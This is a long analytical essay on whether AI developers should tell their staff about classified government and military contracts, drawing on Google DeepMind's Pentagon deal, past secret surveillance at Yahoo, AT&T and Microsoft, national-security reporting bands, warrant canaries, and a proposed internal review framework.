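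Staff who ask their employer not to sign a contract, however, are not trying to approve operations. A company that declines a sale leaves the government free to buy elsewhere, as the Pentagon did when it replaced Claude. But very few companies make the most capable models. If staff at all of them succeeded, the government would have no equally capable substitute, and the companies' refusals would start to look like the veto that Pete Hegseth said no supplier could have.

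The democratic argument also depends on elected representatives knowing enough to oversee the Pentagon. In July, Senator Warren was still complaining that the Pentagon had not given Congress the details of its eight AI agreements. Telling engineers more would not inform Congress, but while Congress lacks the contracts, the Pentagon cannot cite congressional oversight as a reason for staff to stop asking about them.

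Although concern for soldiers' lives justifies hiding the ship, it does not justify hiding from Google's staff that the company has signed a contract, or which unclassified limits the contract contains.

The worker in the shell factory knew she was making shells, whereas Liguori thought she was helping to run electrical grids. DeepMind's staff also had reasons to expect civilian work. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, has said that the terms of Google's 2014 purchase of the company ruled out military or intelligence uses of DeepMind's technology. Google's 2018 principles ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms, but the company removed those commitments in February 2025. Employees can leave over a change like this only if they find out about it. Leaving also has drawbacks. Turner was unemployed when he wrote about his decision, and DeepMind's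 lifelong clause could discourage others from explaining theirs.

### What Google and Hassabis say

Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military and will continue to. *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* (Miller, 2026) reports that Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, defended the contract the day after the letter. Google can also point out that its competitors accepted similar terms and that Anthropic suffered for refusing them. Directors could reasonably take that risk seriously, but it explains why Google signed, not why it kept quiet.

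Hassabis argues that AI companies need to work with democratic governments so that democratic values prevail. He helped announce the removal of the weapons and surveillance commitments in 2025, which is hard to reconcile with his later claim in an interview that "nothing's changed about our principles". The old principles excluded some uses in advance, whereas Google now judges case by case whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its harms. This approach can still lead to a refusal, since Google reportedly stopped bidding for a drone contract after an ethics review. But reviewers could see what that contract was for, and they cannot weigh the harms of uses that an "any lawful use" agreement does not require the Pentagon to disclose.

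Hassabis once wanted formal safeguards that would not depend on trusting anyone at Google. After failing to get them, he told his biographer, he put his effort into "creating real trust" and taking part in discussions when safety questions arose. Turner replies that this participation produced no binding limit in the Pentagon contract. Hassabis may have prevented something worse in private, but staff who have seen neither the drafts nor the negotiations cannot tell. Liguori, while still at DeepMind, told Bloomberg that the company had responded to staff concerns by encouraging them to trust its leaders, but that "it's all left very broad."

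## What happened when other companies hid government work from their staff?

Staff at Yahoo, AT&T and Microsoft found signs of secret government work that their employers had not told them about. At Yahoo they found an unfamiliar program, at AT&T a cable running to a locked room, and at Microsoft records of storage and purchases. From these signs, staff could tell that something was happening, and sometimes how large it was, but rarely what the government did with the data.

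### Yahoo's mail scanner

In 2015 Yahoo built software to search all its customers' incoming email for information that US intelligence officials had specified. Yahoo was complying with a classified order, and the search covered hundreds of millions of accounts, according to a Reuters story republished as Fortune's *Yahoo Has Reportedly Been Spying on Hundreds of Millions* (2016). Reuters relied on two former employees and a third person who knew of the events. An updated version, Hürriyet Daily News' *Yahoo ‘secretly scanned customer emails for US intelligence’*, cites three former employees and a fourth person.

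Reuters reported that Yahoo's chief executive, Marissa Mayer, and its general counsel had the company's email engineers write a program to copy customers' messages for the government to collect, without involving the security team. The security team found the program within weeks and thought hackers had broken in. This was a sensible conclusion, since unknown code that copies email for an outsider looks like a serious intrusion.

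Alex Stamos, the head of security, resigned when he learned that Mayer had approved the program. He told his team that a flaw in it could have let hackers read the stored emails. Mayer's decision to obey the order also upset other senior executives, according to the extract in infoDOCKET's *Yahoo Secretly Scanned Customer Emails for U.S. Intelligence* (2016), which dates Stamos's departure to June 2015.

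The public did not learn of Yahoo's scanning program until October 2016. Yahoo's transparency report, which lists government requests for user data, had omitted it, according to a news article reposted in Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Yahoo scanned users’ email for U.S. intelligence agencies* (2016), though secrecy law may have required the omission. Yahoo called the Reuters story "misleading" and said that the scanning described did not exist on its systems, according to WBUR's *Yahoo Scanned All Users' Incoming Emails For U.S. Government* (2016). The denial was in the present tense and came more than a year after the events. The New York Times then reported that Yahoo had adapted an existing spam filter under a secret court's order. This account differs from Reuters's on how Yahoo built the scanner, but not on whether Yahoo scanned the mail.

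It is not public whether the order stopped Mayer from telling Stamos. It makes sense to keep such a group small, because anyone who knows what the government is searching for could warn the target. But the security team could have checked that the program was safe without knowing the search term, as long as it knew the program existed.

### The locked room at AT&T

Mark Klein was an AT&T technician in San Francisco with no security clearance. In 2002, managers told him and his colleagues to expect an NSA agent, who came to see another technician about a special job. A few months later, Klein visited AT&T's building on Folsom Street and saw workers constructing a new room next to the equipment that routed the public's phone calls. *Declaration of Mark Klein in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* describes how he worked out the rest.

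In October 2003 AT&T moved Klein to Folsom Street to look after its internet equipment on the seventh floor. Fibre-optic cables carry data as pulses of light, and a cabinet there contained splitters, which divide the light into two identical signals. One signal continued across the internet, and the other went down a floor to Room 641A, which only staff with NSA clearance could enter, according to Boing Boing's *How a retired technician handed EFF the proof of NSA mass spying* (2026). Klein's job included connecting new circuits to the cabinet. He also had company wiring documents that showed where the cables went, and while fixing a difficult circuit he learned that AT&T was installing similar cabinets in other cities.

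AT&T could keep Klein out of the room the NSA controlled, but it needed someone to maintain the cables outside. He could see that AT&T was copying its customers' traffic and sending it to the room, but not what happened to the copy. In his written account, which CorpWatch reposted as *AT&T Whistle-Blower's Evidence*, he linked the room to a "TIA-type spy program". TIA stood for Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon data-mining project whose funding Congress had mostly cut in 2003. He was guessing at the room's purpose, which wiring diagrams could not confirm.

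Klein retired in 2004. In December 2005 the New York Times revealed that the NSA was monitoring some Americans' international communications without warrants, and the next month Klein walked into the office of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. EFF used his evidence in a lawsuit against AT&T on behalf of the company's customers. J. Scott Marcus, a former adviser at the US communications regulator, examined the evidence as an expert witness. The summary in EFF's *Intercepting Communications at AT&T Folsom Street Facility* describes the equipment as "well suited" to capturing and analysing large volumes of data for surveillance.

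AT&T asked the court to keep the documents sealed. On 22 May 2006 Wired published Klein's statement and document excerpts anyway. A filing in *Hepting et al v. AT&T Corp. et al* notes that the article seemed to contain details of the secret room that were still blacked out in the court's public copy of Klein's declaration.

The judge refused to dismiss the case that July, and AT&T and the government appealed. Congress then passed the FISA Amendments Act of 2008, which required courts to dismiss such lawsuits if the attorney general certified, for example, that the company had acted on written assurances that the programme was lawful and authorised by the president. The court dismissed the case against AT&T in 2009, an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2011, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2012.

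Supporters of immunity argued that the companies had trusted official assurances after the attacks of September 2001, and that punishing them would make others refuse to help in the next emergency. This is a fair defence of the companies' motives, but the immunity also ended the lawsuits most likely to make AT&T explain under oath what it had done. Customers also sued the government, and in 2015 a judge ruled that Klein could not establish from his own knowledge what the room contained or what it was for. The government's state secrets claim then helped to defeat that case too.

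### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft's case is the closest to the current disputes because its customer was a military using commercial AI models. In early 2025, +972 Magazine's *Leaked documents expose deep ties between Israeli army and Microsoft* described commercial records from Israel's defence ministry and files from Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary. Translation made up about half of the military's monthly use of Microsoft's AI services in the first year of the Gaza war, and OpenAI's GPT-4 made up about a quarter. By March 2024, the military's AI use was 64 times higher than in the month before the war.

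*Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025) reported, from internal company data, that use in the same month was nearly 200 times its level in the week before Hamas's attack on 7 October 2023. Because of that baseline, the two figures do not necessarily conflict. Both sets of records showed a huge increase, but neither showed what soldiers asked the models.

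Microsoft ran a review after employees protested. In May 2025, it reported that it had interviewed dozens of employees, read documents and found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza (Microsoft, 2025). It also said that it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers.

On 6 August, +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, a joint investigation with the Guardian, alleged that Unit 8200, Israel's equivalent of the NSA, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Leaked documents suggested that Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, or about 200 million hours of audio, but did not show how much of it belonged to Unit 8200.

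Microsoft said it had not known of any such surveillance. An Israeli intelligence source said the unit was not supposed to tell executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary exactly what the data was, but "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out". The executives knew that the unit had run out of space on its own servers and that the files were audio.

On 15 August, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. Later that month, workers, former employees and activists set up an encampment at the company's headquarters, according to KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026). The New Arab's *Microsoft cuts Israeli access to products over Gaza surveillance* (2025) reported that a dozen employees had been fired or arrested after protests.

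The investigators reviewed Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, but never opened the unit's files. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025) that these records supported parts of the Guardian's report, including evidence of storage in the Netherlands and the use of AI services. He said the company had therefore disabled certain cloud and AI services. He thanked the Guardian, whose outside sources had information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". Smith gave these commitments as the reason Microsoft stayed out of the files and did not mention any technical barrier.

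The first review, which found nothing, had relied on assurances from staff in Israel that senior executives in the US had begun to doubt, according to a Guardian report relayed by Arab News. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, an analysis by the human rights institute IHRB, concluded that "those who knew most told the least". In May 2026, the head of Microsoft's Israeli office, Alon Haimovich, left after an internal investigation, according to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*. The Jerusalem Post reported a claim that local managers had not been fully open about the ministry's use of Microsoft's systems, though ArcaMax noted that neither Haimovich nor Microsoft had given that as the reason for his departure.

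Some Microsoft employees held Israeli clearances, and at one highly classified unit in the Israeli prime minister's office, cleared employees had to approve and oversee the cloud services. These employees may owe the Israeli government secrecy that Microsoft's headquarters cannot waive, which would leave the company's executives in much the same position as an uncleared engineer when it comes to knowing about the work. When Microsoft finished its inquiry in June 2026, it promised to change how it oversees staff with foreign clearances (Davies and Abraham, 2026, *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures*). Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* also describes a new channel through which any employee can anonymously report suspected misuse of its technology.

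The recordings were gone by the time Microsoft acted. Whistleblowers gave Irish campaigners internal screenshots that allegedly show Microsoft raising the ministry's storage quotas, which let the ministry move the data to Israel quickly. In a complaint to Ireland's data regulator, the campaigners said the transfer began the day after the Guardian's story (The Irish Times, *Complaint filed against Microsoft Ireland alleging it facilitated mass processing*, 2025). Microsoft replied that the customer owned the data and chose to move it, and that the move did not impede its investigation. That is plausible, since Microsoft never planned to read the recordings, but the move could still have hindered a European regulator that wanted to read them. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud, according to an extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource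 Centre.

### Which traces would an AI model leave?

A developer that hosts a model on its own machines would have most of the traces that staff found in these cases. With an air-gapped copy, it would keep some commercial traces but none from daily use. The last two columns of the table are inferences from who controls the machines.

| Trace | Where it mattered | Model hosted by its developer | Air-gapped copy |
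|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar software | Yahoo | The developer's security team could find it | Only the customer could find it |
| Cables and equipment | AT&T | Data-centre staff could notice separate equipment | Only people allowed on the site could see them |
| Amount of use | Microsoft | The developer's meters would normally record it | Hidden unless the customer reports it |
| Purchases and support hours | Microsoft | In the developer's accounts | Still in the accounts of whichever company sold them |

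If a hosted model's government traffic rose tenfold in one night and most of it was translation from Persian, an engineer who saw the usage chart might guess that a military operation had begun. She could not tell from the chart whether analysts were choosing targets or reading appeals for help from trapped civilians. She would learn more from the prompts, but the law or the contract may stop her from reading them, as Microsoft's privacy promise kept the company from accessing the recordings.

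The company that develops a model may not be the one that hosts it. Israel's military bought GPT-4 through Microsoft, and OpenAI said only that it had no partnership with that military. The records that reporters described came from Microsoft and Israel's defence ministry, not from OpenAI. Similarly, when Claude ran on Palantir's platform and Amazon's infrastructure, an Amazon billing clerk might have seen a surge in usage that nobody at Anthropic could see. The accounts would not show the surge if the customer paid a flat fee.

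About a third of the purchases in the leaked Israeli records were for air-gapped systems, so isolation did not keep the sales out of the accounts. The records also listed 19,000 hours of engineering support that the ministry bought for $10 million between October 2023 and June 2024. But they did not show whether any of the air-gapped systems ran GPT-4, or what it was used for if they did. Nobody could trace an air-gapped model from its developer the way Klein traced a cable from a floor where he worked into a room he could not enter, because no cable connects the two.

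These three cases were chosen because the secret came out, so they cannot show how often uncleared staff discover hidden work. The list would not include a program that Yahoo's security team never noticed, or a room whose wiring no uncleared technician had to repair. Staff also had outside help. Klein went to EFF after the New York Times had broken the wider story, and Israeli intelligence sources supplied much of what Microsoft's own records lacked. None of the three cases involved an AI model on a classified US network, and the government has had two decades since Room 641A to learn how such secrets get out.

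## What could a staff right to know still contain?

An employer could tell its staff a good deal about its classified contracts without revealing secrets. It could promise to disclose which contracts exist, which agency signed each one, what the terms permit and forbid, how the company changed what the model refuses to do, and how often executives overrode internal objections. Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind over its Pentagon deal, has designed a system that would also let an engineer ask whether her project meets the company's rules. Many of these disclosures need only management's consent, but any check on what happens inside a classified network also needs the Pentagon's.

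### Promises that need no secrets

A company can most easily promise to tell staff what it can usually announce publicly anyway, such as a contract's existence, its general purpose and, outside intelligence work, the customer's name. The permitted and barred uses depend on each contract, but OpenAI's published clauses show that the Pentagon can accept disclosure of some of them.

Changes to a model's refusals may be easier to disclose than they seem. The developer does the tuning itself, and Anthropic has already announced that Claude Gov refuses less. In a fuller notice, a developer might tell staff that the government version now answers questions about choosing military targets but still won't help design a nerve agent, and give both versions' scores on the same unclassified test. An engineer who read it would know what she had helped to build, though not whether anyone had used it that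 way. An agency could reasonably object to a complete list of the requests the model still refuses, because an enemy might learn from it when an analyst couldn't rely on the software.

Counts of reviews and overrides come from the company's own records. If management reported that it had reviewed nine government contracts in a year and gone ahead with one against its reviewers' advice, staff would learn quite a lot about the review process without learning much about any operation.

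Any such promise needs a deadline. If Google's management had been required to announce contracts internally within five working days, staff would have heard of the April deal at about the time the Pentagon publicly named the company.

OpenAI has made a looser promise. It will review new government work against its *Principles for National Security Partnerships*, build a body of "case law" from the decisions, and share what it learns "with the company", as far as legal and security obligations allow. The principles rule out mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without appropriate human judgment, and uses that evade the law or oversight. According to *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), OpenAI held listening sessions with staff during the drafting and hired the national security expert David Kris to help run the process.

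That is more than most developers offer, but an employee could not enforce it. The principles contain no deadline for sharing a decision, no promise of a count of overrides and no right for anyone to ask about a particular project. OpenAI also expects government officials to do the checking. In *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026), OpenAI offered oversight bodies $5 million in training, support and credits, and said that only authorised officials would receive findings from the tools it develops with those bodies.

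### Reporting in numerical bands

US law already contains one compromise between secrecy and disclosure, which covers government demands for customers' data. The FBI can use a national security letter to demand account and billing records from a communications company. Orders under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) can also cover the contents of messages. Companies generally have to keep these demands secret. According to the Ninth Circuit's opinion in *Twitter, Inc. v. Garland* (2023), the government treated even the number of demands as classified until 2014. After Edward Snowden leaked documents about US surveillance in 2013, the director of national intelligence let companies publish rough totals, and Congress wrote an expanded version of that permission into law in 2015.

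The current text, in the U.S. Code's *Title 50*, gives companies a choice of four formats.

| Width of each band | What the company counts | Period covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Letters, orders for content and other orders, separately | Six months |
| 500 | The same three categories | Six months |
| 250 | One combined total | The previous six months |
| 100 | One combined total | A year that ended at least a year earlier |

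Companies can report the number of targeted accounts in the same bands, and the lowest band always starts at zero. In the two most detailed formats, companies must wait at least 180 days to publish figures on FISA orders, and a company that receives its first order for a new product must leave that order out of its figures for 540 days.

Anthropic's *Government Requests Report* gives a range of 0–99 national security letters, orders and directives for 2024, affecting 0–99 accounts. A reader can infer that the government did not use these powers against thousands of Claude users that year, but cannot tell whether it used them at all. A later figure of 100–199 would show that Anthropic had received at least 100 demands. The report gives exact figures for ordinary legal requests, such as two demands for content, covering eight accounts, in the second half of 2025. OpenAI's *Report on Government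 Requests for User Data* uses bands of 250 and gives 0–249 national security requests for the same half-year, so readers cannot tell from the two reports which company receives more.

None of this covers military contracts, but it shows that the government can accept a rough figure where it would refuse an exact one. The statute also lets the government and a company agree on another format, and a developer could ask the Pentagon for a similar agreement about what it tells its staff.

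Copying the bands themselves would be a mistake. A developer may have only a dozen classified deployments, and "0–99" would conceal all of them. A band starting at zero would also hide whether executives had overridden their reviewers once or never, which is what staff would most want to know. With numbers this small, the company could publish an exact figure late, or without naming the agency.

### Why Twitter could not report a zero

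In April 2014 Twitter, now called X, sent the FBI a draft report on the national security demands it had received in the second half of 2013. It wanted to publish exact numbers, including zero if it had received none, or much narrower bands starting at one. The FBI replied five months later that the figures were classified. Twitter could still say that the demands had affected only an "infinitesimally small percentage" of its users.

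Twitter sued, arguing that the restriction violated its right to free speech. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled against the company in March 2023. The judges applied strict scrutiny, under which the government must show that a limit on speech is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. They found that the government had met this test, relying mainly on classified statements that Twitter never saw. One of Twitter's lawyers had passed a background investigation, but the government refused to show him the statements because he had no need to know what was in them.

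An FBI official gave the general reasons for keeping exact figures secret in an unclassified statement. According to the official, exact figures over several years would show where the government was concentrating its surveillance and where it was not. A figure of zero would help a spy find a safe way to communicate. If one company published its figures, others would want to do the same, and an adversary could combine them to see which services the government watched.

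The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2024, according to SCOTUSblog's *X Corp. v. Garland*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which had supported Twitter in court, called the ruling "disappointing, dangerous" and warned that it could encourage wider censorship of companies that never chose to take part in an investigation. The warning is fair, since rulings that rely on secret evidence are hard to contest. But the FBI's point about zero is also good, and it would apply to some facts about AI. A developer that told staff every year until 2027 that it had no contract with a particular intelligence agency, and then stopped, would have disclosed the contract by 2028.

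One part of the court's reasoning helps employees. When it considered what procedures the government owed Twitter, the court drew on older cases that distinguish what people learn through a confidential official process from what they already knew. A state can stop a grand jury witness from repeating someone else's testimony, but must eventually let him repeat his own. By analogy, a developer has a better claim to tell its staff how it trained a model than what a military command later did with it. The analogy is imperfect because Twitter received its orders unwillingly, while a developer that signs a classified contract has agreed to keep secrets.

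### When harmless facts add up to a secret

The FBI's worry about combined figures also applies within a single company. Suppose a developer's annual report to staff lists one Top Secret contract with a military command. The company also advertises for Persian-speaking engineers in Tampa, where US forces in the Middle East have their headquarters. A notice about refusals mentions that the newest government version answers more questions about warships. Anyone who read all three could guess that the command was using the model to plan attacks on Iran's navy, though none of the three facts would be secret on its own.

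To prevent this, someone with a clearance and the agency's guidance has to read the disclosures side by side before they go out. Merging categories also helps. Reporting one total for all Pentagon customers, for example, would make the guess about Tampa much harder.

An agency could easily stretch the argument, because almost any fact can combine with another to suggest something. Obama's executive order on classification limits this by allowing a collection to be classified only if it reveals something that the separate items do not. A developer could ask the agency to identify the new fact, at least to a cleared employee, and then remove or make less specific only the item that reveals it.

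### Turner's two rules and three kinds of deployment

Turner drafted his proposal while he was trying to stop Google's deal, and Google signed without adopting it. He later published it as *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, addressed to any AI supplier. It covers defence, intelligence and police customers at every level of government, in the United States and abroad.

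The Framework sets two rules, which Turner calls Standards. Under the rule on force, the company's AI may not be part of a system that selects and attacks targets unless a person exercises real judgment over each attack. An officer who approves recommendations faster than he can assess them does not meet that requirement. Defences that shoot down incoming missiles are exempt. Under the rule on profiling, nobody may use the AI to produce profiles or risk scores from bulk data about people who were not already individual subjects of an investigation. For Americans, and for anyone on US soil, the government would also need an individual order from a judge. Data that an agency buys also counts as bulk data.

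OpenAI's principles on the use of force are looser than Turner's. They do not require a human decision on "every discrete system action", and would let people set the type of target, the area and the duration in advance. The same drone system could therefore satisfy OpenAI's reviewers but not Turner's, so an employee who hears that a project is "compliant" needs to know which standard it was reviewed against.

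Turner then ties each use to a way of running the model. Any use that meets the two rules may go ahead on the company's cloud, where the company can monitor use, update its filters and suspend service. The same applies to machines on the customer's premises if they stay connected to the company and its cleared staff have access. In both cases, the company must be technically able to cut off service within 72 hours of finding good reason to suspect a violation. The chief executive and the chief scientist would decide whether to do so, and they could restrict particular functions instead if a full suspension would endanger personnel.

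An air-gapped customer would be allowed to use the AI only for work outside both rules, such as translation or predicting when an engine will need repair. The company would also give the customer a narrower model, after trying to remove its ability to choose targets or profile people. Turner accepts that a determined customer might restore those abilities, and asks only that doing so not be worthwhile. The licence would expire after 12 months.

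These limits would rule out several existing arrangements. Anthropic could not monitor Claude Gov on Palantir's platform, and Los Alamos runs a general-purpose OpenAI model on its own supercomputer. Under the Framework, both deployments would need a connection to the developer or a narrower model. The limits would still allow an air-gapped translation model to turn millions of intercepted calls into text. Another company's software could then search that text for suspects, and the translation model's developer would see none of this.

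### The Review Body

A seven-member Review Body would compare each contract with the two rules. At least four members would come from AI research and two from the teams that sell or install the company's products for government. Those two could not review their own teams' deals. The remaining member would come from outside AI research and could be, for example, an expert in the law of war. Two or three of the seven would hold a Top Secret clearance with access to compartmented intelligence. Turner wants the majority to remain uncleared so that secrecy rules don't bind them.

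The chief scientist would appoint the members. If he left, the body's chair would take over his powers under the Framework. Google would have needed this provision within months, because its chief scientist left in August.

A contract that might involve targeting or profiling would need a review before signing. The body would have ten working days after receiving complete documents, and could extend that once by another ten. If it reached no finding in time, the company could sign. Other contracts could go ahead at once, and the body would review them within 15 working days. If a customer insisted on "all lawful use", the body's cleared members and the company's general counsel would have to see the government's legal memos on the intended uses. A neutral auditor acceptable to both sides would also check compliance.

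The body could find a contract compliant, in need of modification, or non-compliant, but it could not block one. The chief scientist or the chief executive could override a finding of non-compliance by explaining the decision to the body in writing. If at least six members still disagreed, or five if the dispute concerned the rule on force, the matter would go to a committee of the company's board, which would not have to act. Turner included that step partly as something he could give up in negotiations. The body could veto only changes to the monitoring systems on which its own work depends.

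The main pressure on executives would come from an annual report to everyone who works on the AI systems concerned. It would give the number of contracts reviewed, the findings, the cases where secrecy prevented a full assessment, and the number of overrides, with whether the chief scientist or the chief executive made each one. Management could abolish the review body only after giving the same staff 30 days' notice and a list of its unresolved findings.

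The power of this arrangement depends on how much staff care about the number. A report of three overrides would matter a great deal only if the company's best researchers were ready to leave over it. In April, such a report would at least have given Google's employees a fact to argue about that did not come from a leak.

### One employee's question

Suppose an uncleared engineer maintains the software that feeds phone-location records from a Pentagon command into her company's model. She knows the format of the data but not its purpose, and she wonders whether the command is scoring ordinary people as possible threats. Under the Framework, she can ask the Review Body's staff whether the deployment complies. She must get one of six answers within ten working days.

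| Answer | What else she learns |
|---|---|
| Compliant | Nothing more |
| Requiring modification | Whether the changes are pending, in progress or overdue |
| Non-compliant, leadership override | Which rule it breaks, and whether the chief scientist or the chief executive allowed it |
| Under review | When the review should finish |
| Not yet reviewed | Her question starts a review if either rule might apply |
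| Outside scope | Nothing more |

Suppose the body had already examined this deployment. A cleared member read the classified design and wrote an unclassified summary for his colleagues, saying that the system fails the rule on profiling because it scores people nobody had identified beforehand. The members voted five to two that the system was non-compliant and told the chief scientist within two working days. He passed the matter to the chief executive, who decided to continue and gave her reasons in writing. The same five members still disagreed, but they needed six to go to the board.

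The engineer therefore receives the answer "non-compliant, leadership override", which names the rule on profiling and the chief executive. She doesn't learn whose phones are involved, why the chief executive went ahead or how anyone voted. The staff who answer her do not tell her manager. The company can't require her to keep working on the deployment to keep her job, or penalize her for requesting reassignment. Her colleagues see the override counted in the report at the end of the year.

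This right is modest but probably useful. It would have given Sofia Liguori, who resigned from DeepMind over its military work, an option between staying silent and resigning. But the deployment would continue with another engineer, and a manager who received a sudden request for reassignment could easily guess the reason.

The wording also leaves two gaps. First, only people assigned to a government deployment may ask about it, so an engineer who improves the general model it uses would have to rely on the annual report. Second, employees have the right to leave a project only if management overrides a finding. If management accepted the finding but never finished the changes, employees who asked would be told "requiring modification, overdue" and would have to stay. Turner could close the second gap by extending the right to anyone assigned to a deployment whose changes were more than,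 say, 90 days overdue.

### Can a company declare its own findings unclassified?

In the section on classified contracts, Turner accepts that the government may classify information about its own programmes, sources and methods, but argues that a cleared member's unclassified summary is an employee's professional judgment about whether the company's product meets the company's standards. On this view, the existence of a concern, the direction of a finding and the unclassified reasons for it are "not subject to government classification authority".

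An employee who writes a document that reveals classified facts must give it the same classification as those facts, no matter who employs him. A reader told that "the deployment at this command breaks the rule on force" would learn that the command uses the model to select targets and that human checks on it are weak. An agency could well regard both facts as secrets about a military capability, and a company policy could not overrule it.

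The Framework also forbids using classification to hide a contract's existence, agency or purpose from the Review Body. A company can impose that rule on its own managers, but not on a government that keeps the existence of some programmes secret. Clearances would not be enough to give the members access either, as Twitter's lawyer discovered, unless the contract made their review part of the work.

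Turner does provide for disputes. Cleared members would be trained in what they may write. If someone asserted that a summary contained secrets, the general counsel would examine the legal basis, and the company would pay for an outside lawyer to advise the member. In the meantime, the member would still have to report concerns to company leaders unless the outside lawyer confirmed a credible legal risk to him. The Framework also promises that the company will not make him speak at the risk of prosecution, which is hard to reconcile with that duty. Under the industrial security rule that binds contractors, by contrast, a company that challenges a classification must keep the information secret until it wins. Turner should have followed that rule, because a member who shared the summary too early could go to prison, and the disclosure could not be undone.

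A company that helps draft a contract's classification guidance could better protect most of the answers by asking the agency to list all six, along with the annual counts, as unclassified. An agency that agreed would have little basis to object when an engineer later received one of them.

Many findings would not need secret facts. If a contract gave the company no way to monitor a use that involved targeting, the body could find it non-compliant from the unclassified text alone. The reported terms of Google's deal, which say only that certain uses "should not" happen, would probably fail for that reason. Because such a finding would describe only the contract, it would reveal nothing about any operation.

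### Trusting the cleared members and the lawyers

The four or five uncleared members would have to vote on material they had never read. A cleared colleague might write that human control was adequate because officers reviewed every recommendation, without mentioning that each review took eight seconds. The Framework therefore requires reasons as well as a conclusion. A majority could also send a second cleared person, possibly from outside the company, to examine the same deployment and write a separate summary.

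A second opinion would catch carelessness and some bias. It would not help if the agency showed both reviewers the same incomplete file, and the agency would have to approve the second reviewer's access. Turner also does not specify which members should hold the clearances. People on government sales teams are the most likely to already have one, so the only members able to read a classified file could be the two whose departments profit from such contracts. Requiring at least one cleared researcher would easily fix this.

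Legal privilege would keep the findings themselves from staff. A US company can usually refuse to give a court confidential communications with its lawyers that were made to get legal advice. Turner would therefore have a non-voting company lawyer take part in every discussion. The findings, the executives' explanations and the body's replies would all stay confidential, and only the general counsel could release them. An engineer who received the override answer could not judge whether the chief executive's reasons were good.

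Turner has a practical reason for this. He points to a 2026 appeals court decision that upheld a $42 million verdict against CACI, a defence contractor, over torture at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. Careful records could help a company show a court that it had taken reasonable care. But a written finding that a deployment broke the company's own rules, followed by an executive's decision to continue, would also be very strong evidence for someone suing over a death. Few general counsels would allow such a record unless it was protected by legal privilege, so Turner settled for the count without the reasons.

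Attorney-client privilege may offer less protection than he expects. Having a lawyer in the room doesn't make a conversation privileged, and US courts generally ask whether legal advice was a main purpose. A body that spends its time applying an ethical standard might fail that test, and executives who understood this would write shorter explanations.

### Would the Pentagon sign?

Turner expected that the Pentagon "wouldn't want terms at all". The Framework rejects the "any lawful use" language that Hegseth ordered into AI contracts. It also demands monitoring, a power to suspend service, and access to the government's legal memos. Each resembles something that the Pentagon punished Anthropic for seeking, or feared that Anthropic already had. Both sides must also agree on the neutral auditor, so the Pentagon could block every audit by rejecting every candidate.

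Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have refused his terms, but argues that Google could then have walked away, and that showing independence earlier might have helped it form a common front with OpenAI and Anthropic. A common front would make the terms harder to refuse, though xAI would probably have stayed out of it. OpenAI reported in March that the Pentagon planned a working group with the leading AI developers and cloud providers, where the companies could raise the matter.

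If the Pentagon refused to sign, Google could still set up the Review Body immediately, let it read the unclassified contracts, publish the number of overrides and allow engineers to leave a non-compliant project. The Review Body would learn less about classified deployments and would often have to report that it could not check them. Staff would still learn how many such deployments there were, because the annual report would count the reviews limited by secrecy.

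### Warning by silence

Some companies have tried to get around secrecy orders with a canary. They regularly publish a statement that something has not happened, and stop publishing it when it does. An AI developer might post a notice on its intranet every month: "We have no contract that lets a customer use our models for targeting without our monitoring." If the notice did not appear one month, staff would infer that the company now had such a contract.

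Defenders of canaries argue that the government can order a company to keep quiet but can hardly order it to publish a lie. That argument has some force, but a security officer who withdraws a notice because he knows a classified fact, intending his colleagues to understand, is still passing that fact on. The Ninth Circuit did not rule on canaries, but it upheld a ban on reporting "zero", and a canary is a repeated report of zero that stops when it is no longer true. A cleared employee who has signed a nondisclosure agreement would be unwise to assume that withdrawing a notice is legally safer than disclosing the fact directly.

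Staff can also learn very little from a canary. If the June notice were missing, the company might have signed a new contract, a lawyer might have become nervous, or someone might have been on holiday. Staff would then learn nothing more if the July notice were missing too.

The Framework would openly give staff some of the warnings a canary is meant to give. If management cut the Review Body's budget or access and did not fix the problem within 15 days, the body would have to tell staff within another 24 hours. A member who resigned over the handling of findings would announce the general nature of the disagreement without anyone's prior approval. Both statements would describe the company's own conduct in plain words, so nobody would have to signal a secret. A canary is likewise acceptable provided the company would be free to announce the fact outright.

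### Refusing contracts that forbid the answers

A company has the most freedom to set terms before it signs a contract. Turner's Framework would bar it from any contract where classification prevents the monitoring and suspension he requires. A developer could likewise refuse any contract that stopped it from disclosing to its staff the contract's existence, the customer, the main limits on use and the six answers. No employee would then have to choose between informing a colleague and obeying the law, because the company would not have agreed to keep secret anything it had promised to tell staff.

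A ban on contracts whose customer is kept secret from staff would mainly affect intelligence work, because an agency that hides its relationship with a supplier would have to buy elsewhere, even for harmless work. A narrower rule could allow a few such contracts if the company told staff how many there were. The agencies might object even to sharing the number, for the FBI's reasons, but a figure that combined all agencies and was released a year late would be hard to exploit.

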